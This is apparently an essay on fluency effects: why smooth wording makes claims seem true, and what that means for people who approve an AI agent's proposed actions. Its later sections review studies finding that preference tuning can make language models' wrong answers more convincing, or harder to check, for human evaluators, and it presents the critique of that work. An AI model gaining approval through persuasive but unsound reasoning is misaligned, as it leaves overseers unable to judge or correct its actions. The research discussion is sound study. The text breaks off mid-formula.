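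Some evidence suggests that people judge ease against a standard they carry with them. *Everything's Relative* discusses experiments by Lanska, Olds and Westerman on whether people recognise words they have seen before. Ease affected recognition to a similar degree whether each participant saw a mixture of easy and hard items or only one kind, presumably because those who saw only one kind compared the items with an internal standard. Recognising a word is different from judging whether a statement is true, so the result doesn't contradict the vanishing effect, but it makes it risky to assume that uniformity always cancels the influence of ease.

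There is also little data on uniform lists. Of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected, only 5 come from designs in which one group judged only repeated statements and another only new ones. Their estimate for these is 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible both with no effect and with one larger than usual. The failure to reproduce the contrast finding also weakens the case for relative ease, at least where the ease comes from colour. Nearly everything psychologists know about the illusory truth effect comes from people reading mixed lists, but an approver who works with one agent reads something much closer to a uniform list.

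### What people already know

Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that knowledge did not keep people from being swayed by ease. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. The statements contradicted common knowledge, for example by saying that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear.

They also proposed a model to explain why. In this model, a person who reads the sari statement may answer straight away from the feeling of ease, and searches memory for the correct word only if that doesn't happen. In the rival model, the person searches memory first and relies on ease only if the search finds nothing. Under the first model, an approver who once helped a customer with the phone app might accept the request without thinking of the app. Under the rival model, the approver would remember the app and so wouldn't rely on ease. In December 2025,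 *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reopened the question of whether ease takes priority over memory in this way.

The basic finding doesn't depend on the model, and it is less alarming than it sounds. If repetition raises the average rating of the sari statement from 1.5 to 1.8 on a six-point scale, there is an illusory truth effect, but people still think the statement is false. Approval is different because the answer must be yes or no. A small shift changes the outcome only for requests that were already close to the threshold for approval.

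Repetition also affects some claims less than others. The reviewers of the 2026 meta-analysis mention that it may not raise the judged truth of highly implausible claims or headlines phrased as questions. Whether a statement is true seems to make little difference. *Peer Review File* quotes effects of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, which were not reliably different. This would be expected if people rarely know the answers to the trivia.

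### Judging accuracy at first reading

The effect depends more on what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the meta-analysis, it was 0.47 when participants only read or listened to the statements, and 0.42 when they did some irrelevant task with them. It fell to 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero, when they had to judge whether each statement was true.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with claims about products from invented brands such as Yorido and Pulki. They also tested whether people rely less on ease of reading when much of what they read is advertising. In the first experiment, 527 participants each read 60 claims. A label identified each claim as advertising or as the result of a scientific study, or gave no source. For one group, 60% of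 the claims were advertising and 20% came from studies, and for the other group these proportions were reversed. After doing some arithmetic, everyone rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones.

Both groups rated the repeated claims as truer than the new ones, and the proportion of advertising made no difference. Participants had probably noticed the proportion, because in earlier work with similar proportions, people who had seen mostly advertising were more likely to guess that a claim came from an advertisement. But the participants in this experiment seem not to have used it when they judged truth. A general notice that an agent's statements are often unreliable might have as little effect on an approver, although an approver who sees the agent's mistakes firsthand has a stronger reason to adjust.

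In the second experiment, participants judged the truth of each claim when they first read it. New claims then seemed just as true as repeated ones, again regardless of the proportion of advertising.

This helps, perhaps because a question about truth makes people think harder or hints that some of the statements are false. Some participants may also just remember and repeat their earlier answer, which would remove the effect without making anyone more careful about ease. The protection may not last. Hasher and colleagues' participants also judged truth at the first session, and repetition still raised their ratings weeks later. In another pair of experiments, people who judged truth twice showed no effect after ten minutes but showed one after a week.

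An approver judges a request when it arrives, but may have already read its claims in progress messages while thinking about something else. That is close to the passive reading that produced the largest effects.

Another approach is to signal that particular statements are false. In the next table, a positive number means people rated repeated statements truer than new ones, and a negative number means the opposite. The figures come from the supplement by Ye and colleagues.

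| Signal that a statement is false | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A label such as "false" | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| A source known to be unreliable | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Feedback straight after each judgement | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
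| Feedback later on | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |

Feedback looks the most powerful, but most rows contain so few results that their order could easily change. Participants who learn that a statement is false can also reject it from memory the next time, without interpreting ease any differently. Wording that expresses doubt seems to remove the effect, but wording that expresses certainty was also associated with a weak effect (0.16, from seven effect sizes), so the doubt itself may not be responsible.

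### Learning to read ease as a sign of falsehood

In Unkelbach's 2007 training study, participants first judged statements that were easy to classify as true or false, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and learned after each answer whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours, so the false statements were easier to read. Participants then judged harder statements without feedback, such as the claim that Methuselah was Noah's grandfather, and tended to believe the ones in faint colours. The training also affected their response to repetition, and they rated new statements as truer than ones they had seen before.

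*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* found, however, that what people learn in training doesn't always carry over to later judgments. In its first experiment, 45 students went through a similar training of 60 statements. For some students, the false statements were the ones in strong colours, and for others they were the ones that had appeared before. Students trained on colour went on to favour faint statements. Those trained on repetition answered accurately while they were getting feedback, but once it stopped they went back to believing repeated statements more than new ones.

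In the second experiment, 53 students had only the colour training, and the test varied both colour and repetition. Students who had learned that strong colours meant falsehood favoured faint statements, but they still favoured repeated ones too. Students judged 65% of statements to be true when they thought they had seen them before, compared with 46% when they thought the statements were new, and this gap didn't reliably depend on their training.

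One possible reason is that repeated statements are more likely to be true in daily life, and an hour in a laboratory can't undo years of experience. People have no such experience linking colour with truth. The training may also leave the old habit intact and add a new one that applies only where people learned it. An approver who did well in a training exercise might then return to the old habit at work.

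The training also depended on quick feedback about statements that were clearly true or false, which approvers seldom get. If the agent deletes accounts that belong to paying customers, complaints might arrive weeks later, when the approver may have forgotten how the request read. After reading in five progress messages that the accounts were inactive, even an approver who had learned to distrust smooth prose might still believe it.

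## Experiments on arguments and explanations given by people

Unlike a trivia statement, the request to delete the customer accounts contains an argument. The argument is that nobody has logged in, so the accounts are inactive, and a reader can ask whether that conclusion follows. Ease of reading could still do harm by making a bad argument more convincing or by making readers less inclined to examine it.

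### Long words and the reader's opinion of the writer

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a score from −7 (a confident no) to 7 (a confident yes). The original excerpts averaged 0.67, versions with only every third word replaced averaged −0.17, and the fully altered versions averaged −2.1.

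Swapping words mechanically can also produce sentences that sound wrong, so Oppenheimer tried the reverse. He mechanically replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and students thought the simplified version's author was more intelligent than the original's author. He also compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and the same essay in an ordinary and an ornate font. The instructions were in the same font as the essay so that readers wouldn't blame the writer for choosing it.

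The scores in the table are ratings of the author's intelligence on a seven-point scale, except in the first row, which gives the admission score. The p-values in the last column are calculated from the reported test statistics. Each is the probability of a result at least that strong if the change in the text had no effect.

| Change to the text | Students | Easier version | Harder version | p-value |
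|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer words in admissions essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| More complex translation of Descartes, author not named | 39 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| Shorter words in a dissertation abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| Ornate font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| Faint, streaky printing | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

(The 39 students include some who knew that Descartes was the author. They rated him higher with both translations, but the gap was similar, and the p-value covers both groups.)

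Oppenheimer calls all five effects reliable, which psychologists usually take to mean a p-value below 0.05. Only the last row clearly meets that standard. The font result meets it only with a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. The statistic for the admissions essays doesn't meet it, although a test for a steady trend across the three versions does. Four results in the same direction are more convincing together than any one alone, but the effect is less certain than its fame suggests.

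The last row shows the opposite effect. Oppenheimer waited until the department's printer was low on toner and then printed some of the questionnaires. Students who got the faint copies rated the writer as more intelligent and were keener to admit the applicant. His explanation is that people can easily see why a faint page is hard to read, so they try to disregard the difficulty and overcorrect. Approvers who know that a language model wrote a request can just as easily see why it reads well, so they might ignore its smoothness or even hold it against the request. However, an experiment with 27 students and a badly printed essay is weak evidence for that.

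These students judged the writer rather than the argument, so the experiments don't show that short words make a bad argument more convincing. They do show that polished writing can be harder to read. An essay full of thesaurus words is still formal and mostly grammatical, but readers liked it less. They may also think less of an agent that writes in an inflated style.

Readers may also have misjudged the writers. Oppenheimer cites a 1999 study in which Pennebaker and King found that students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have higher SAT scores and exam grades. Long words were thus a weak sign of ability in ordinary student writing, but the readers at Stanford took them as a sign of lower ability. Both findings can be true if able students use long words where they fit and the ones Oppenheimer substituted from a thesaurus didn't fit.

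How readers judge a difficult text seems to depend on why they think it is difficult. *academic jibberish* cites a 1988 study by Nell, in which undergraduates, librarians and lecturers in English literature all tended to see more literary merit in passages that were harder to read. Oppenheimer suggests that his results would reverse if readers came to believe that intelligent people write difficult prose.

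### Sentences that sound profound

Impressive wording can sometimes make a sentence seem profound even when it has no content. Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, asked 280 students to rate how profound they found sentences that websites had assembled at random from fashionable words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." The sentences are grammatical but have no discernible meaning. Their average rating was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). People who did better on tests of reasoning tended to give lower ratings.

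Calling a sentence profound is very different from believing an unsound argument. Many readers politely assume that a sentence means something, and "profound" commits them to very little. There was also no plainly worded version of the same nonsense, and perhaps there couldn't be one, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the impressive vocabulary contributed. The request to delete the accounts is also more specific, since an approver can check whether anyone has logged in since January 2024, while there is no way to check whether wholeness quiets phenomena. The closest equivalent in a request would be a phrase such as "to ensure alignment with data governance best practice", which sounds like a reason but gives the approver nothing to check.

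### Does difficulty make people think harder?

In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre reported that people reason better when a text is hard to read. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

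Twenty Princeton students who read the three puzzles in a normal font solved 1.90 on average, and twenty who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues proposed that people mistake the difficulty of the font for difficulty in the problem, and so think more carefully. If they were right, a request that reads easily would make the approver feel that the decision is easy too and accept the first answer that comes to mind.

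*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this famous result with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit from the difficult font. The 3,657 people who read the normal font solved 1.43 puzzles on average, and the 3,710 who read the difficult font solved 1.42. The confidence interval for the difficult font's effect runs from 0.06 fewer puzzles solved to 0.05 more, so any real benefit must be tiny. About 70% of the participants came from one large online study, but Meyer and colleagues still found no effect when they counted each study equally.

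Alter and two of his colleagues had suggested that the difficult font helps only people who are able to solve the puzzles. The pooled data don't support this either. Yale students solved 2.16 puzzles on average with the normal font and 2.09 with the difficult one. In two of the studies, participants got a second attempt after learning that the tempting answers were wrong, and 2,145 of them then solved all three puzzles. These people had the ability, but on their first attempts they had done almost equally well in both fonts (2.46 and 2.45).

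Meyer and colleagues also found that the original result depended entirely on one puzzle, about machines that make widgets. In the difficult font, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with only 4 of 20 in the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the students with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance.

The difficult font did slow people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53. They may have spent the extra time deciphering letters or wondering about the font. So a company that made its approval screens harder to read to encourage more careful decisions would probably get slightly slower decisions of the same quality.

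The pooled result covers only one test. Alter and colleagues also reported that people did better on syllogisms, short logical arguments in which a believable conclusion may not follow from the premises. That task is closer to an approver's, because "no logins, therefore inactive" is believable and doesn't follow. Meyer and colleagues list five attempts to repeat the syllogism result, of which one succeeded. Another experiment found that hard-to-read lettering made people rely less on superficial features of a persuasive message, an effect the pooled data don't cover. In six more recent, large preregistered experiments on consumer decisions, people instead relied more on shortcuts when a choice was hard to process.

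If a difficult font doesn't make people reason better, an easy one probably doesn't make them reason much worse. This inference is safest for a text's appearance. Clear order and familiar words also make a text easier to read, but they do so by helping readers understand what it says, which can make a bad argument less persuasive.

*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which Rennekamp rewrote a real company's financial disclosures in more and less readable versions by changing sentence length, vocabulary and syntax. People who read the clear version reacted more strongly to the content, judging the company more favourably when the news was good and less favourably when it was bad. If people approving an AI's proposed actions reacted the same way, clear writing would help them tell sound requests from unsound ones, because it would make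 sound requests look better and unsound ones look worse.

However, this works only if the text includes the bad news. If the agent's request had mentioned that the login column records only website visits, clear prose would have helped an approver see the problem. Since neither version mentioned it, clarity could only help the approver understand an argument that left out the crucial fact. The clear financial reports improved people's understanding, but also made them more willing to trust the reports themselves.

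Readers also use ease of reading to predict how much effort an action will take. In a study by Song and Schwarz, described in the same review, people read identical instructions for an exercise in an easy or a difficult font. With the easy font, they expected the exercise to take less time and were more willing to make it part of their routine. An approver might similarly think of a deletion as simple housekeeping because its description is simple, even without finding the argument more convincing.

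### Pauses and rising intonation

People may also express weak reasoning in a noticeably different way from sound reasoning. If all arguments were equally polished, readers would lose that warning. The clearest evidence that this difference sometimes exists comes from speech.

In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) recorded people answering general-knowledge questions. The speakers also rated how strongly they felt that they knew each answer, and were tested on whether they could recognise the right one. Other people listened to the recordings and rated how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long delay or ended on a rising tone. When a speaker failed to answer, a long delay raised the ratings, presumably because it sounded as though the speaker had almost remembered.

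Delayed answers might also have sounded different in other ways, so Brennan and Williams edited the recordings to test the effect of the delay itself. Listeners rated an answer higher when it came after one second than when it came after five. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" made them doubt an answer more than leaving it silent did.

Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues filmed people answering factual questions in conversation and found that speakers' feeling of knowing correlated with their facial expressions as well as with what they said. When speakers gave an answer, unsure ones departed from a neutral face and voice more often than sure ones. When speakers gave no answer, unsure ones did so less often, which matches what listeners had inferred from delays.

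Listeners can learn only how sure the speaker feels from these cues, so their accuracy about the facts is limited by how well that feeling matches what the speaker really knows. A colleague who has never heard of the phone app will say "they're inactive" without a pause, and a listener will correctly conclude that the colleague is sure.

Experiments suggest that a hesitation lowers the judged truth of the sentence that contains it, but not of everything else the speaker says. Listeners probably infer that the speaker is unsure, since a fluent sentence spoken in an uncertain tone has a similar effect. Some hesitations are expressed in words, so they can also appear in writing. For instance, people often add "I think" or "I believe" when they report details that someone merely suggested to them.

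Hesitation can also be a good sign. Someone who pauses over the bat-and-ball problem may be noticing that 10 cents doesn't work, while someone who answers at once has probably not checked. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* predicts that people who think of only one answer themselves will learn less from such signs of deliberation in others, because they assume that everyone answers as they would. If so, approvers who think of only one answer would be the worst at reading these signs, even though they most need the warning.

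### Explaining a choice one did not make

Hesitation should be most useful when a person has invented a reason, because an invented reason may have nothing to do with how the person decided. To test this, researchers need explanations they know are invented. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University found a way to produce them.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. But for three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected. Sauerland reports in *This is the person you selected* (2014) that participants failed to notice 308 of 354 switches, or 87%. Some people mentioned only in the interview afterwards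 that something had seemed wrong. By a broader count, in Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), participants noticed up to 26% of the switches. By either count, participants explained a choice they had not made after most of the switches. The researchers call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

Choice blindness extends beyond brief looks at strangers' faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) invited supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents, and asked the shoppers to taste or smell their choice again and explain why they chose it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Choice blindness in financial decision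 making*, McLaughlin and Somerville switched people's pension choices, and their 100 participants noticed at most 37.2% of the switches.

Johansson and colleagues expected people to show less emotion, give fewer specifics and express less certainty when they invented reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. In the 2005 experiment, independent raters scored the explanations on all three measures without knowing which ones followed a switch. The raters found no differences between real and invented explanations on any measure.

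Untrained raters might miss some differences, so in the 2006 study Johansson and colleagues examined a new set of explanations in more detail. The 80 participants noticed 27.5% of the switches. After removing those cases and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of choices that the participants hadn't made. They counted various kinds of words to measure features such as certainty, specificity and complexity. They also used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts by how their words tend to occur together in a large body of writing. This method could have picked up differences that nobody had thought to look for.

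They also tried to make any difference easier to see. Some participants only stated their reasons, in about 20 words on average. The experimenter encouraged others for up to a minute by nodding, smiling and asking follow-up questions, and their explanations averaged 97 words. The analyses found very few differences between the real and the invented explanations, although people might be expected to run out of things to say when encouraged to elaborate on an invented reason.

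The published extracts show how alike explanations of real choices and invented ones could be. One person, explaining a real choice, mentioned nice eyes, paused, added "neat haircut, neat hair", said "ehm", paused again and ended with the nose. Another, explaining a choice they had not made, said without stumbling that the face had a lot of cheek, looked soft and receptive, and had a generous nose. Some of the invented explanations also contain pauses and false starts. But Johansson and colleagues picked extracts from the two groups that roughly matched, so the extracts don't show how common hesitation was in each group.

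Samples of this size can't reliably reveal a small difference. If the invented explanations averaged 0.2 standard deviations higher on a score for how hesitant they sound, a comparison of 163 explanations with 228 would miss the difference about half the time. But a difference that small would barely help a listener tell invented explanations from real ones. If 25% of the real explanations sounded hesitant, about 32% of the invented ones would, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

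A more serious problem is that participants may also have invented their explanations when nobody had switched the photographs. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, someone asked to explain a choice works out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, and has the impression of remembering it. If participants did this in both cases, the 2006 study compared two sets of invented explanations, and it is not surprising that they sounded alike.

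That would not reassure an approver, because it would mean that colleagues had been sending confabulated reasons all along, in their usual style. But it would leave open whether an accurate account of a decision sounds different from an invented one. An engineer who ran a query and wrote down what she saw has better access to her reasons than someone who preferred a face after looking at it for four seconds.

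### Not knowing and not telling

Participants in the choice-blindness experiments might have noticed the switch and played along to avoid embarrassment. Their explanations would then be lies rather than confabulations, and the experiments would show only that people are good at hiding what they noticed.

*Change blindness to choice blindness*, which describes computerised versions of the experiment, gives two reasons to doubt this. In one version, 20 students rated both faces after each choice and later tried to remember which face they had originally picked. They were right 92% of the time after ordinary trials, but only 33% of the time after switches they hadn't noticed. The researchers also asked people whether they would notice if someone switched the pictures in an experiment like this. Of those who had missed every switch, 85% thought they would. It would be odd for someone who was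 hiding that they had noticed to say this.

Most participants therefore seem not to have known, though some trace of the original preference may survive. In another study, experimenters altered people's ratings of faces, and most people didn't adopt the altered ratings once they learned about the trick.

This helps to explain why the two lines of research produced conflicting results. The speakers in Brennan and Williams's study hesitated when they felt unsure. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments who missed a switch had no reason to feel unsure, because they believed they were describing a choice they had just made. A liar, by contrast, knows the true reason and has to keep it out of the answer. Some studies link hesitation with deception, but those experiments provide little evidence about liars, because hardly any of the participants seem to have been lying.

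So rough writing is probably a fair sign that the writer has doubts, but a poor sign of mistakes the writer is unaware of. The example of the hundred proposals, with its likelihood ratio of 4, didn't separate the two. Suppose that only half of the weak proposals come from people who doubt them, and that 60% of these are rough. The other half come from people who are confidently wrong and write just like people who are right, so only 15% of theirs are rough. Then 37.5% of all weak proposals are rough, and the ratio falls to 2.5. For the confidently wrong half alone the ratio is 1, which means that roughness is no evidence of a weak proposal.

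If an agent then takes over and writes everything smoothly, the approver loses a warning about the first kind of weakness. Nothing changes for the second kind, which came with no warning even when people wrote the requests. The request to delete 41,200 accounts belongs to the second kind if the writer has never heard of the phone app. A colleague in that position might still write "i think", but only out of habit or because of some other doubt.

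Written messages probably revealed even less than speech. Typing removes pauses and rising tones, and a writer can delete a false start before anyone sees it. Typing errors and missing punctuation remain, but they are signs of haste, which these experiments didn't study. The nearest evidence is Pennebaker and King's correlation between long words and exam results. It suggests that writing style reveals something about the writer's general ability, as a carefully tailored cover letter once could, but it doesn't show that the style of a particular message reveals whether its argument is sound.

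The content of the invented explanations was better evidence that they were invented than how they sounded. According to *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), participants in the 2005 experiment often gave reasons that fitted the face they had been handed and not the one they had chosen. A listener who knew only the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it, but anyone with both photographs could have seen that the reason didn't match the choice. An approver who wonders whether the agent made up its argument about logins afterwards could similarly open the script that produced the list and check whether it uses login data.

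## Whether a language model's wording varies with the quality of its reasoning

People who feel unsure sometimes hesitate, and listeners notice. If a language model's prose also changed when its reasoning was weak, an approver could learn something about that reasoning from the wording of its requests. The most direct test would compare many sound outputs with many unsound ones from the same model. More often, researchers compare a model's text before and after a stage of training. This shows where the model's usual style comes from and sometimes which signs of error the training removes.

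### How training produces polish

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. After "These accounts have had no logins since January and are therefore", training raises the probability of "inactive" because people tend to continue such sentences that way, and no step checks the claim against account records. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plausibility as Failure* that this objective rewards coherence and plausibility over factual truth. Plausible text is often true, but the objective has no separate term for truth.

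A model with only this training is called a base model. It has learned from edited articles and manuals, but also from careless forum posts, so it can continue a careless message carelessly. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which developers choose partly because they are helpful and well written. In preference tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Often a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

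P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. (A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.) If the people comparing answers prefer neat lists and a confident tone, the language model will tend to produce more of both, including on subjects where its answers are often wrong.

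Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of this later training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had seven versions of two small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write 1,400 very short stories, then measured how well an unrelated model could predict each word. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, made OLMo-2's stories 9.2% less surprising by this measure and Zephyr's 24.9% less surprising. Preference tuning did not add to these reductions, which were 7.0% and 24.0% afterwards, so most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning.

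Preference tuning may also narrow a model's writing by reducing the variety among its answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which preference tuning had this effect and fine-tuning did not. A model's sentences can become more predictable while its answers still differ from one another.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their fully trained counterparts the same human-written openings, taken from news articles, college essays and three other kinds of text. They kept only continuations of similar length and ran them through software that detects AI writing. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the trained models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% of the trained models' texts and 2.9% of the base models'. The style that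 people recognise as machine-written therefore comes mostly from training after the base model stage.

A recognisable style isn't the same as polish, and detectors miss many differences that a reader might notice. Still, a feature that appears in 98.5% of texts can't help much to separate weak reasoning from sound. Suppose 20 of every 100 texts are weakly reasoned. Even if every text that Pangram failed to flag were weak, the absence of the style would identify only 1.5 of the 20.

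Anand and colleagues also located part of the style inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity over its output, subtracted the base model's average from the trained model's, and removed the difference while the trained model was writing. For 8 of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the texts still seemed relevant and coherent. This suggests a model can gain or lose much of the style without a large change in what it writes about. They did not test whether the quality of the arguments changed.

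### What the preferences reward

The psychology of fluency may affect models through the people who help train them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text and attributes this to well-established findings in cognitive psychology. If this is right, models learn the annotators' preference for text that is easy to process.

To test whether style alone influences preferences, researchers have to vary it while keeping the content the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They rewrote the plain versions too, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

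The exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices on average (−0.12), but a positive correlation with a strong reward model's preferences (+0.36). Reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. They chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people mostly preferred it too. The reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, choosing against the majority more than half the time.

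The difference may come from the training data. In 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer had structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, a list may come with a better answer, so a reward model can learn to treat lists as a sign of quality and reward them even when the content is no better. Participants in Unkelbach's training study similarly learned to use a statement's colour as a sign of truth.

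People also favour some of these features when they vote. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both people and GPT-4 preferred longer sentences, bold type, lists and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger. Length seems to matter most. When *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) added length and formatting to the formula for predicting which answer wins, length had the largest effect.

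*RSI Arena* (2026) made a similar adjustment to 795 human votes on answers from ten models. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 365 rating points to 208. Better models may also write longer answers for good reasons, so style may not account for all of that 43% reduction. Median answer length still correlated with the ratings after the adjustment (0.72, down from 0.78), though neither correlation is precise with only ten models.

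Reinforcement learning can also take a preference further than the examples it was learned from. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a language model trained with one reward model wrote substantially longer answers than those the reward model had learned from. It also used many more headings, lists and bold phrases. Training with a different, multilingual reward model made answers slightly shorter, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen answers.

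Better training can weaken these tendencies. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that preference models gradually lose their bias towards length as training scales up. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons to the training data in which the exaggerated version always lost, and disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

There is also little evidence that training makes models prefer smooth prose in itself. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their models to judge pairs of stories, and further training raised the preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, though the data can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points. Training did make the models more sensitive to length when judging, which matters for companies that send an agent's requests to a second AI system for approval. The evidence that preferences favor length, lists and a confident tone is therefore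 stronger than the evidence that they favor ease of reading.

### More approval without more accuracy

Annotators often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, so preference tuning could make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, tunes a model to a reward based on people's judgements.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests.

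In one version of the reading task, the reward came from a model of people's judgements about such arguments. In another, it came from a model of general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. Approval rose in all three versions, but accuracy barely rose in any of them.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
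|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

When the reward came from judgements of arguments, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. When it came from general preferences, about half of the model's answers were correct, and the error rates imply that discernment fell from about 18 percentage points to 4. The evaluators therefore became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more likely to accept answers overall.

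The evaluators' comments suggest one reason. Before the tuning, the model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed these contradictions. After the tuning, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, so a visible sign of weak reasoning had become rarer. Wen and colleagues gave examples of this but didn't count how often it happened.

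Incorrect programs became harder to read after the tuning, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. The students had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Training can therefore mislead people by making an output harder to follow rather than more polished.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran this training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score only by arguing better.

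Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They acknowledge that they reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

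Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check it. Their own paper also reports that when they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which fits the criticism.

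The figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary preference tuning. They are more relevant to training in which the judge can't check the facts, such as when someone rewards an agent's explanations without checking them against the database.

### Assurance without information

Preference tuning can also change whether a model admits that it lacks information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, study this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They measure indifference with a Bullshit Index:

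Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

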